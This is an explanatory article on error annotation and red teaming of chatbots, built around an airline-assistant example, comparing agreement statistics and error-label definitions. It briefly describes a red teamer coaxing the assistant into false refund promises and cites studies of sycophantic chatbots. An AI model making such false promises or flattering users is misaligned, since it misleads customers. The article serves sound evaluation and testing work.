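# Error annotation and red teaming: how people test conversational language models for faults

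## Error annotation, red teaming and how agreement is measured

Error annotation and red teaming are two ways to look for faults in a conversational language model, the kind of system that runs a modern chatbot. In error annotation, people read the model's replies and mark types of error that the organisers have defined in advance. In red teaming, people converse with the model and try to make it fail. Developers and researchers use both methods before and after a chatbot's release. Both methods produce percentages, and readers can easily mistake one kind for the other.

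Suppose an airline's website has an assistant that answers questions about bookings. The airline draws 100 replies at random from last week's conversations and gives them, along with its policy pages, to a rater, a person who judges replies by given instructions. One reply states a baggage allowance that appears nowhere in those pages. The rater marks it as a hallucination, which is content stated as fact that the supplied source does not support or that is false. Another reply explains how to claim compensation but leaves out the deadline, so the rater marks it as missing information. A reply about seat selection to a passenger who asked about travelling with a dog is marked off-topic, and a breezy sales pitch to someone rebooking for a funeral is marked as a tone error. The marks give an error rate for each type, though the results depend a good deal on how the label instructions are worded.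 If the rater finds hallucinations in 5 of the 100 replies, the rate is 5%. Because the sample was random, that figure also roughly estimates the rate for all of last week's replies, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

The airline also employs a red teamer, who tries to get the assistant to promise refunds on the cheapest fares, which allow none. She holds 40 conversations, and 6 of them end with a promise. Engineers can study the six transcripts and repair the failures. Her attack success rate is 15%, but that is a share of her attempts and does not mean that 15% of customers would get a false promise. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each message counts as one, and the 40 conversations ran to 320 messages, the same six failures give a rate of less than 2%.

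Red teaming can find rare faults that annotators would probably miss in a random sample of conversations. Suppose an airline's assistant falsely promises a refund once in every 5,000 ordinary conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations has about a 2% chance of including such a promise, but at 50,000 conversations a day the assistant makes ten of them daily. A determined red teamer might find the fault in an afternoon. She would learn almost nothing, though, about how often the assistant gets baggage allowances wrong for customers who simply ask, which annotators can estimate from a random sample. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that Air Canada was held liable in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its customer-support chatbot.

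### Where the two methods come from

Error annotation is older than conversational language models. In the translation industry, quality assurance typically means that a qualified person marks the errors in a sample of translated text by hand, as *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) describes. The first widely used standard, LISA, has between 20 and 123 error types and three levels of severity. The car industry's SAE J2450 has fewer types and two levels. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a later framework, lets users choose and weight their own error types. The score is the sum of the rater's error counts, weighted by severity, and a translation passes if its score is below a threshold. For chatbots, raters mark errors in replies instead of translations.

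Dialogue research also needed names for errors. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of chatbots that help users with a specific task. They found that studies define and measure the same quality, such as satisfaction or correctness, in many different ways, so readers often cannot tell what a score measures.

Red teaming comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues credit the US military with the term and attribute the "red" to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified computer systems and find their weak points before an enemy did. *The Malicious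 Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed such exercises for AI.

The meaning of "red teaming" broadened as the practice moved from computer security to generative AI, where Gillespie and colleagues observe that it increasingly includes provoking undesired or incorrect responses. Stealing a password is clearly a break-in, but getting an assistant to promise a refund only produces a wrong sentence. Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria. For this reason, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) asks organisers to state which adversary they are considering, which weakness they are looking for and what counts as success.

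### Why one overall score is not enough

Likert ratings and preference judgements are quicker ways to have people evaluate a chatbot. A Likert rating is a score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A preference judgement is a choice of the better of two replies or conversations. Both leave the rater to weigh everything at once.

Nobody can tell afterwards what produced the result. Suppose the airline's assistant averages 4.2 out of 5. It could have lost points for coldness or for inventing baggage rules, which need different repairs, and a warm, fluent reply with a false allowance in it may well have earned a 4. The airline can learn from preference judgements which of two versions people like better, but both versions may be promising refunds. Likert scales have a further problem, which James (2026) describes for continuous scores in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. Two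 raters' scores can be perfectly correlated even though one rater consistently scores lower than the other.

Translation research offers some evidence that marking errors is useful for more than diagnosis. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) presents a comparison in which overall scores put many translation systems in a single group, while MQM error marks told them apart better. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites earlier work in which pairs of raters using MQM reached agreement of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, significantly better than with methods that ask for an overall score. These results may not carry over to chat, because raters there often lack the kind of source text that translation raters can always check against.

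A reply can contain none of the listed errors and still be useless to the passenger, a problem that error labels miss but an overall rating might catch. Even high ratings of ordinary conversations don't show the airline how the assistant will respond to someone determined to get a refund.

### Measuring agreement between raters

An error rate is only as reliable as the labels it is based on. Researchers usually check the labels by having two raters label the same replies and measuring how closely they match, which is called inter-rater agreement. The check also matters in red teaming, because someone has to decide whether a reply like "we will look into returning your fare" counts as a promise.

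Two raters, A and B, now check the airline's 100 replies from before. Each marks 5 as hallucinated. Both mark the same 2 replies, A alone marks 3, B alone marks 3, and neither marks the remaining 92.

Percentage agreement is the share of replies with matching labels, here (2 + 92) / 100, or 94%. Despite this high agreement, each rater missed three of the five hallucinations that the other marked. Both raters report an error rate of 5%, but the rate is 2% if the airline counts only the replies that both marked, and 8% if it counts those that either marked.

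Nearly all of the 94% comes from replies that neither rater marked, and with a rare error that happens almost by itself. Had A and B each ticked five replies at random without reading anything, they would still have agreed on about 90.5 replies in 100. Statisticians therefore correct for chance. Write *a* for the observed agreement and *e* for the agreement to expect by chance. The corrected figure is

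(*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

which is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1. The statistics below all have this form, and for two raters with a yes/no label they differ almost entirely in *e*. In the formulas, which follow AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, *p* and *q* are the shares of replies that A and B mark, *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, and *n* is the number of replies.

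| Statistic | Chance agreement *e*, two raters | *e* in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| Fleiss's kappa | *m*² + (1 − *m*)² | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | *m*² + (1 − *m*)², with *a* raised to *a* + (1 − *a*)/2*n* | 0.905 | 0.372 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*m*(1 − *m*) | 0.095 | 0.934 |

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters and lets each have a separate marking rate. Fleiss's kappa pools the rates, and with two raters it equals an older statistic, Scott's pi. Its real use is with larger groups. For each reply one takes the share of rater pairs that agree (if two of three raters mark a reply, one pair in three agrees), then averages over replies. It requires the same number of ratings for every reply. Krippendorff's alpha does not, which makes it handy when raters skip items. Its general definition is 1 minus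 observed disagreement over expected disagreement, and since the analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, a 4 against a 5 on a Likert scale can cost less than a 1 against a 5. (James equates alpha for two raters with Cohen's kappa. By AgreeStat's formula it is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size.)

AC1 differs from the other coefficients in how it estimates chance agreement. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed it for cases where raters agree on nearly everything but kappa is still low. Honda and Ohyama (2020) explain the reasoning in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. AC1 assumes that raters agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guesses at random, and that such guessing produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximated it by 4*m*(1 − *m*), which is 1 when raters mark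 half of the items and shrinks towards 0 as the label gets rarer. In the airline example this is 0.19, so the estimated chance agreement is half of that, 0.095.

Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the raters deserve credit for agreeing on the 92 replies that neither marked. There is a case that they do, because a rater who checked a reply against the policy pages and found nothing wrong was not guessing. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call kappa's behaviour here a paradox that biases its estimates, and Honda and Ohyama cite simulations in which AC1 had lower bias and variance than kappa.

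Vach and Gerke (2023) criticise AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2*m*(1 − *m*) is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same marking rate disagree. (In the example, 0.095 is exactly 1 − 0.905.) If raw agreement stays the same, AC1 therefore rises as a label gets rarer, while kappa falls. The simulations measured bias against a "true" value that Gwet had defined within AC1's own framework, so AC1 was bound to come closer to it. The objection is especially strong for error annotation, because the two raters who ticked five replies each at random would score a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90.

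A few variations on the 100 replies show how the figures move.

| Marks by A and B | Replies both marked | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| 5 and 5 | 3 | 96% | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 50 and 50 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 and 0 | 0 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |

Kappa is unstable in this table because the raters marked so few replies. With one fewer shared hallucination it would be 0.16, and with one more it would be 0.58. James recommends reporting confidence intervals, which for rare errors will be wide unless the raters read far more than 100 replies.

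Kappa also drops to exactly zero whenever one rater never uses the rare label, whatever labels the other rater gives. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in which pairs of annotators checked the output of the study's pipeline and judged the vast majority correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave only the dominant label, and the study relied on AC1 and raw agreement as signs of strong reliability. Those figures support the claim that the annotators seldom disagreed, but they are poor evidence that two annotators would catch the same mistakes, because one annotator in each of those subsets caught none.

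Verbal grades make the confusion worse. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and those above 0.80 "almost perfect", though they admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. On this scale, the airline's raters are "fair" by one statistic and "almost perfect" by the other. Such conflicts also happen in practice. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which used diagnoses of personality disorder, reports one set of ratings that was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke argue that the scale should never be applied to AC1, and that nobody should pool the two statistics in one analysis.

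So a study with an AC1 of 0.93 has not shown better agreement than a study with a kappa of 0.37, since both numbers can describe the same marks on the same replies. The two statistics are close when raters mark about half of the items, as in the row with 50 marks each, but hallucinations in a decent product affect far fewer than half of the replies. Even two kappas are hard to compare if errors were common in one study and rare in the other. In the table, raw agreement of 94% corresponds to a kappa of 0.88 in one row and 0.37 in another.

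None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right. As James stresses, agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently, and two raters who share the same misreading of the fare rules will agree perfectly. It is safest for a study to print the plain counts (here 2, 3, 3 and 92), from which a reader can compute any of the statistics. AC1 alone is not enough, because in the last row of the table it is 0.94 even though the two raters had no hallucinations in common.

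## How raters are asked to label errors, and how far they agree

Before the airline's raters can count errors, someone has to define each label and decide what question the raters should answer. The wording affects both the error rate and how much the raters agree.

A passenger writes that his father has died and that he is flying to Lisbon tomorrow evening for the funeral. He has a Light ticket and asks whether he can add a suitcase and what it would cost. The airline's policy reads: "Light fares include one cabin bag. Passengers may add one checked bag of up to 23 kg for €35 until 24 hours before departure. At the airport the price is €60." The assistant answers: "Great news! You can add a suitcase of up to 25 kg for €35. Lisbon is gorgeous at this time of year, so why not treat yourself to a seat with extra legroom?"

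The reply contains a hallucination (25 kg), omits the deadline, goes off topic to sell a seat and is insensitive to a mourner. Most raters would probably agree on these faults, but they could easily disagree about whether "Lisbon is gorgeous" is also a hallucination, whether the reply needed to include the airport price, and whether the seat offer is off-topic, tactless or both.

Lists of dialogue errors often go back to the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, sufficiently informative, relevant and clear. *CoPrUS* (2024), a paper on making benchmark dialogues more realistic, treats an error as a departure from these maxims and traces how researchers adapted the idea to dialogue systems. Higashinaka and colleagues published a first taxonomy of errors for chat-oriented systems in 2015 and refined it in 2019 and 2021. Taxonomies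 for task-oriented systems, such as booking assistants, are older. Hallucination, missing information and off-topic replies each break one of Grice's maxims. Tone fits less well, since the fourth maxim concerns clarity rather than kindness.

### Hallucination

A rater can check a reply against a supplied source or against the world. To check it against a source, the rater needs the text, the reply and usually the conversation before it, and marks anything in the reply that does not follow from the text. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the text does not contain it, so if the assistant had correctly added that Lisbon airport has two terminals, a rater working from the baggage policy would have had to mark it. A rater checking against the world would accept that statement, but would mark a baggage allowance copied accurately from an outdated policy page. This rater also needs more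 to go on, such as a reference answer, a search engine or knowledge of the subject.

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, asked the source-only question about human-written conversations. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one of the three collections they studied, a speaker has a snippet of about 27 words on the topic. Raters choose among five labels. "Entailment" means the snippet supports everything in the reply, "partial hallucination" means it supports only part of the reply, and "hallucination" means it supports none of it. "Generic" covers replies like "Sounds good", and "uncooperative" covers replies faithful to the snippet that do not fit the conversation. Two linguists labelled 200 replies with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.89. Crowdworkers then labelled 4,000, and kappa was 0.75 on 500 replies that each had three raters.

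The linguists labelled 62% of the replies as containing some hallucination, although no language model had written any of them. Much of this is due to the definition, which counts opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinations because a snippet cannot support them. These made up about half of the total. The crowdworkers found hallucinations in 74.4% of the replies. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 12 points in a sample of 200, so the crowdworkers probably used the label more freely than the linguists did. The crowdworkers' kappa does not measure this difference, because it compares them only with each other.

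CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, ask raters to ignore an opinion if the rest of the reply draws on the source, and to mark the whole reply if it contains only opinion. Raters would therefore ignore "Lisbon is gorgeous", because the reply also gives the €35 price, which is in the policy text. Under Dziri and colleagues' rule, the opinion would make the reply a partial hallucination even if the assistant had given the right weight limit.

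Three raters labelled every output in CH-Wang and colleagues' study. On whether an output contained any hallucination, Fleiss's kappa was 0.39 for news summaries, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. Raters of summaries had a whole article to search, while the others had one sentence or a few attributes. But hallucinations were also rarer in the summaries (28% of outputs, against 70% for dialogue and 54% for restaurant descriptions), and this alone can lower kappa. The dialogue figure is well below Dziri and colleagues', even though both studies used snippets from Wizard of Wikipedia. Some of the gap may be because a rule about opinions is easier to apply when it has no exceptions, but the studies also had different raters and replies.

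Inferences are also hard to label. CH-Wang and colleagues' guidelines rule out conclusions that the source does not explicitly give. If the attributes list a restaurant as not family-friendly, raters must mark "adults only" in its description as an error, because a place can be bad for families and still admit children. Such a rule might not suit the airline. A strict rater would mark "You need to book the bag by this evening" as an error because the policy text contains no such sentence, even though it is correct for a passenger who flies tomorrow evening and is the most useful thing the assistant could have told him.

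Agreement tends to look higher in studies that check text against facts about the world, mainly because of what the raters are shown. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of Arabic questions and answers, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer contains a factual error. This figure compares experts with reviewers who could already see the experts' labels and a reference answer, so the reviewers were partly confirming the experts' work. In *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) had GPT-4 insert falsehoods into true biographical sentences, then showed two native speakers each true sentence alongside its altered version. After 45 minutes of training, the speakers reached kappas of 0.75 in English, 0.72 in Arabic and 0.81 in Turkish. They only had to name the type of change, not discover that anything was false.

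Raters without such help agree less often. In *REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025), a Russian dataset, three raters see a user's request and two replies, then answer "Which response is more truthful?" At least two of the three gave the same answer for 89.3% of the pairs, one of the lowest shares among the dataset's ten error types.

All of these figures concern whole replies. Raters can also mark spans, the specific words that are wrong, which gives engineers a better idea of what to repair. CH-Wang and colleagues ask raters to mark the smallest span that would have to change for the reply to match the source. In the airline's reply, that is "25". Their raters generally agreed on which item was wrong but not on where it began and ended. For example, one would mark "high rated" where another marked only "high". *Enoki* (2026) likewise reports that annotators of benchmark data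 often mark correct words around an error along with the error itself.

This has a large effect on the scores. Suppose one of the airline's raters marks "25" and the other marks "up to 25 kg". They agree perfectly at reply level. A common measure for spans divides the number of characters both raters marked by the number either marked, which here gives 2 out of 11, or 0.18. *HalluTruthQA-4K* reports 0.83 on this measure, again from reviewers who could see the first set of marks. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers replies about images, avoids the confusion by measuring agreement separately for whether there is a hallucination, what type it is and where it lies.

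### Missing information

Researchers can check for omissions by asking a rater, "Is anything important missing?" To answer, the rater needs the user's message and the source, and must work out unaided what a complete answer would contain. Alternatively, researchers can give the rater a list of what should appear and ask about each item.

In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) had raters check replies against a list of arguments. Their chatbot answers questions such as whether abortion should be legal, using one to three supplied arguments for each side. Omitting a supplied argument completely is a coverage error, and adding one that was not supplied is a hallucination. Ten external raters saw the question, the supplied arguments and the reply, and each of 274 replies was judged by five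 of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for coverage errors and 0.60 for hallucinations. The majority judgment matched the researchers' own labels on 94% of replies for coverage errors and 90% for hallucinations. Chang and colleagues classed borderline cases separately as "ambiguous errors", where the model drops half of an argument, repeats one, swaps the two sides or turns a "consensus" into "unanimity".

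The list of arguments may explain why the raters agreed more on omissions, since they had at most six to check. However, no rater in the study worked without the list, and the raters saw the same arguments when they looked for hallucinations.

*HighRES* (2019) had people highlight what mattered in news articles, which is roughly what a rater without a list has to do mentally. Fleiss's kappa, calculated word by word, ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 across articles. Agreement was much higher, between 0.56 and 0.69, in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024), where three raters worked through a list of the input data and recorded whether the generated text mentioned, omitted or distorted each item. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that people find it easier to say whether an item is present than which items matter.

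The closest thing to an experiment on people is *CARE* (2026), which tests software that flags suspected omissions in medical summaries. Three clinicians looked for important missing sentences, and a randomly chosen part of the documents came with flags. All three covered more of the true omissions when they had flags. Some of that gain is automatic, because an omission counted as covered if the software had flagged it, but the clinicians also highlighted more true omissions themselves. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and three clinicians are too few for a firm conclusion. A flag is also a stronger hint than a neutral list of required items.

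Automated judges, language models used in place of raters, also detect omissions better when they work from a list. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from clinical notes and asked judges to score the notes. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.50 to 0.63 at telling a note with an omission from the complete version, where 0.5 is chance, against 0.79 to 0.94 for notes with added or altered content. Rewording the question did not produce usable detection. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked each one against the note, though even the best method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. About a third of the improvement came from the list and the rest from requiring a separate verdict on every fact.

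People do not necessarily have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. A list of what should appear in a reply probably helps human raters agree, but the size of the effect is unknown because none of these studies had people rate the same replies with and without one.

Someone also has to write the list of what a reply should contain. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) describes a procedure in which annotators break a reference summary into small units of content and look for each one in the system's output. *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that these units have no workable definition, so different people write different lists. For the suitcase question, one person might list the price, the weight limit, the deadline and the airport price, and find one item right, one distorted and two missing.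 Another might treat "€60 if you miss the deadline" as a single item and count one omission instead of two.

Experts often disagree about whether a specific omission matters, even when it is pointed out to them. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged 250 candidate omissions that a program had found in 25 hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71, a raw agreement of 72% and a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.43. The same clinicians also judged 250 candidates from a rival program on the same summaries. At least one considered 83 of these meaningful, and both did so for 17. Raw agreement was almost the same, but kappa was about 0.18. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of commercial software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine and reached an AC1 of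 only 0.24. About two thirds of the suspected omissions that the audit's own review panel rejected were rejected because the fact was not material or was not needed in that kind of note.

A fact's location can also determine whether raters count it as missing. According to *One note in three*, one widely used scheme requires the fact to be in the right section of the note, while the audit's panel accepted it anywhere. Similarly, if a chatbot gave the deadline two replies earlier, the guidelines must settle whether this reply had to repeat it. Partly because of such choices, omissions make up from 23.1% to 86.3% of all errors in the audits that *One note in three* compares.

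### Off-topic replies

A rater needs the user's message and the earlier conversation, but not the policy text, to decide whether a reply is off-topic. When the decision is difficult, it is usually because the reply is only partly off-topic. The airline's assistant answered the question about the suitcase before it moved on to legroom, so a rater who labels the reply as a whole could reasonably not label it off-topic.

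*REPA* deals with this by asking raters separately which reply better follows the user's request and which has less redundant information. Its example of redundancy is an answer about flights from Moscow to Khabarovsk that suddenly turns to what a pencil and an aquarium have in common. Raters can choose either reply or answer that both are good or both are bad. The legroom offer would count against a reply only on the redundancy question.

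For redundancy, at least two of the three raters agreed on 90.4% of pairs, but raters choosing at random among the four answers would do so 62.5% of the time. *REPA* reports shares of 100% for harmfulness, contradiction and refusal, but these are weak evidence of reliable labelling because such faults were probably rare and the shares are not corrected for chance.

A separate label for relevance also keeps researchers from mistaking a drop in hallucination for an overall improvement. Dziri and colleagues tested a model called CTRL, which its developers had trained to stay close to the source. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it hallucinated in 36.0% of its replies, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary GPT-2 model. But 42.0% of CTRL's replies were uncooperative, and most of these copied large pieces of the snippet whether or not they fitted the conversation.

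People seem to understand relevance in much the same way. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had six pairs of researchers write guidelines for rating chatbot replies, without contact between the pairs. All six pairs based "appropriateness" on whether the reply makes sense in the context of the conversation. Crowdworkers who followed these guidelines agreed with one another only moderately, with kappas from 0.37 to 0.58, but they agreed more on appropriateness than on most other things they rated.

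### Tone errors

To judge a reply's tone, raters must see the message it answers. "Great news!" would be fine for a family packing for the beach, but this passenger has just lost his father. The airline must therefore ask raters whether the reply's manner suits someone in his situation. If it asked them to rate friendliness instead, the reply might score well.

Untrained raters and specialists often rate the same text differently. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowdworkers with trained experts on 21 components of empathic communication. Agreement between the two groups, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 with a median of 0.33. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. An airline that relied on crowdworkers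 would therefore probably find fewer cold replies than one that relied on experts. Whether that is a mistake is debatable, because the passengers whose impression matters are not experts either.

Raters agree even less about flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people read conversations with a chatbot and rated its flattery from 1 to 9. Two people's ratings of the same conversation correlated at only 0.22, yet average ratings still distinguished a deliberately sycophantic chatbot from an ordinary one. Such tone scores can be good enough to compare two versions of an assistant over many conversations, even though one person's score for one reply means very little.

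Raters disagree about flattery partly because it has several components. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Perceived empathy had a correlation of 0.45 with excitement and almost none with obsequiousness. So one rater may mark an exclamation mark as gushing while another reads it as warmth, and a single tone label cannot show what each rater meant.

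Narrower questions seem to work better. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) asks raters to judge separately whether the user's message contains a cue, whether the reply shifts towards the user, and whether the quality of the answer suffers as a result. Raters also had to point to evidence and give a short reason. Three raters labelled 48 interactions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for the cue, 0.64 for the shift, 0.72 for the loss in quality and 0.67 for the final verdict. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people judged whether replies endorsed the user's conduct and agreed on average 75.2% of the time, which is modest for a question with two answers. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.87 for whether a model's answer was sycophantic.

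All or most of the raters in these last three studies were the papers' own authors. Because they had written the definitions, an outside team with the same instructions would probably agree less.

### Units, severity and guidelines

The organisers also have to choose the unit that a rater labels, which may be a word, a sentence, a reply or a whole conversation. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) points out that agreement is easier to calculate when everyone works with the same units than when raters highlight freely. Missing information can't be highlighted in the reply, so Chang and colleagues instead highlighted the words in the supplied arguments that the output left out. The airline's rater could likewise mark "until 24 hours before departure" in the policy text. Having raters explain each mark helps show whether two raters who marked the same words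 objected to the same thing. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), for example, every span has a category and a reason.

If raters may give only one label per fault, they will disagree about faults they both noticed. The legroom offer is both off-topic and tactless, so a rater who has to choose could pick either label. Allowing several labels removes that problem, but finer categories still usually lower agreement. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, kappa falls from 0.92 for the presence of an error to 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its detailed type. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, it falls much further, from 0.87 for whether an answer is sycophantic to between 0.35 and 0.46 for how the reasoning drifted.

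Merging categories also loses information. In *HalluVerse25*, raters give a 0 both to sentences without a hallucination and to ungrammatical ones, so the label doesn't show which of the two the rater meant. Labels that correspond to repairs are a sensible compromise for a company. In *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021), three experienced customer-service agents chose labels that recommended a fix. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.68 over about 1,050 conversations.

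Raters may also have to say how bad each error is. Translation researchers who use MQM commonly count a minor error as 1 point and a major error as 5. Two of the airline's raters could therefore find the same four faults in the Lisbon reply, give them the same labels, and still score the reply differently.

| Fault | Label | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25 kg" where the policy has 23 kg | Hallucination | minor, 1 | major, 5 |
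| No mention of the 24-hour deadline | Missing information | major, 5 | major, 5 |
| Offer of a seat with extra legroom | Off-topic | minor, 1 | minor, 1 |
| Cheerful sales talk to a mourner | Tone error | minor, 1 | major, 5 |
| Total | | 8 | 16 |

If the airline fails any reply with more than 10 points, the reply passes with one rater and fails with the other, even though they agree on every label. A written rule would help, such as counting an error as major if it could cost the passenger money. The wrong weight limit would then be major, since he may have to pay for the extra two kilos at the desk, and both raters would give the reply 12 points. But the same rule makes every tone error minor, including the one this passenger is most likely to remember. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians instead rated from 0 to 5 how much harm an error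 could do to the patient if nobody corrected it.

Fox and colleagues found that two language models grading the importance of clinical details without a written rubric had a kappa of 0.177. Two models using a written rubric reached 0.662, but they were a different pair grading different details, so the rubric may not account for all of the difference. Evidence from people is more limited but encouraging. Two clinicians applied the rubric to separate sets of findings, and their grades matched the existing ones exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

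Organisers usually find the gaps in their rules by trying them out. CH-Wang and colleagues had 17 people label 50 examples of each kind of output, looked at where they made mistakes or disagreed, rewrote the guidelines, and then had three raters label everything from scratch. Some disagreement always remains, and projects handle it differently. CH-Wang and colleagues counted a word as hallucinated if two of the three raters had marked it. The raters in *HalluVerse25* discussed each disagreement until they settled on one label. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output* suggests keeping everything that anyone marked and removing false alarms later, which suits rare errors because a majority vote discards anything only one rater noticed.

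Revising guidelines until raters agree can make them seem more consistent than they will be on new replies, as an experiment by Lee and colleagues showed. Six pairs of researchers began with the same chatbot replies and the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, each rated on a five-point scale. The members of each pair labelled 50 replies separately, then compared results for half an hour and agreed on rules for the difficult cases. Two pairs had to relabel the same 50 replies until their average kappa reached 0.7. The other four labelled new replies each time, and none of them reached 0.7. Some of the first two pairs' success must have come from relabelling replies they had just discussed, since their agreement dropped whenever they moved to new ones.

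The pairs had also come to define the criteria differently. For information content, one pair rated how specific a reply was, while another rated its length and whether its facts were correct. Some pairs judged humanlikeness from the reply alone, so they could rate a reply that parroted the user as perfectly human. Others also considered the conversation and gave such a reply a low score. Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's guidelines to crowdworkers who had agreed well with the researchers on a trial batch. The workers' kappas on 400 replies were as follows.

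| Crowdworkers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using pair 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using pair 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using pair 1's, one using pair 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average of pairs 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average of pairs 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

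Different guidelines had little effect on agreement about appropriateness, except among workers using pair 2's, but they clearly lowered agreement about humanlikeness. More surprisingly, two strangers using pair 1's written guidelines hardly agreed at all about information content (first row), even though pair 1 had reached the 0.7 threshold between themselves. The researchers had evidently reached much of their shared understanding in conversation and not written it down.

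These were five-point ratings of rather vague qualities, and raters have less room to apply their own rules to a yes-or-no question about a baggage allowance. But the airline's guidelines contain many similar decisions, such as whether an opinion about Lisbon counts as a hallucination. If the airline replaces one labelling contractor with another and the hallucination rate falls from 5% to 3%, the assistant may not have changed. The airline can check this by having both contractors label the same replies.

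## Error labels compared with ratings and preferences

Labelling every reply is slow. An airline could instead ask its raters to give each conversation one score out of five, or to choose between two versions of the assistant, but the translation studies suggest that it would learn less that way. Finch, Finch and Choi tested this for chatbots in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2023). They had raters judge the same 400 conversations with four methods, including their own set of yes-or-no labels, ABC-Eval (short for "Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation").

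### The conversations, labels and raters

Forty-six undergraduates produced the conversations by chatting with randomly assigned pairs of bots about anything they liked. Each conversation had at least 30 messages, about half of them from the bot, and each of the four bots took part in 100 conversations. Finch and colleagues had started with six bots but dropped two after a trial. One of them, designed to give empathetic replies, answered the question "So, what do you do for work?" with "I am sure you will do great!"

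The students scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities: consistency, emotional understanding, engagingness, grammar, informativeness, proactivity, relevance and overall quality. After every second conversation they also chose the better of the two on each quality. Raters who had not taken part then judged the conversations in these ways:

| Method | What the rater does | Median time |
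|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval, all 16 labels | Marks each label as present or absent in every reply | 25.6 min |
| ABC-Eval, final selection of labels | The same, with fewer labels | 15.2 min |
| Reply ratings | Scores every reply from 1 to 5 on the eight qualities | 19.9 min |
| Conversation ratings | Scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on the eight qualities | 2.8 min |
| Side-by-side choice | Picks the better of two conversations on each quality | 4.4 min |

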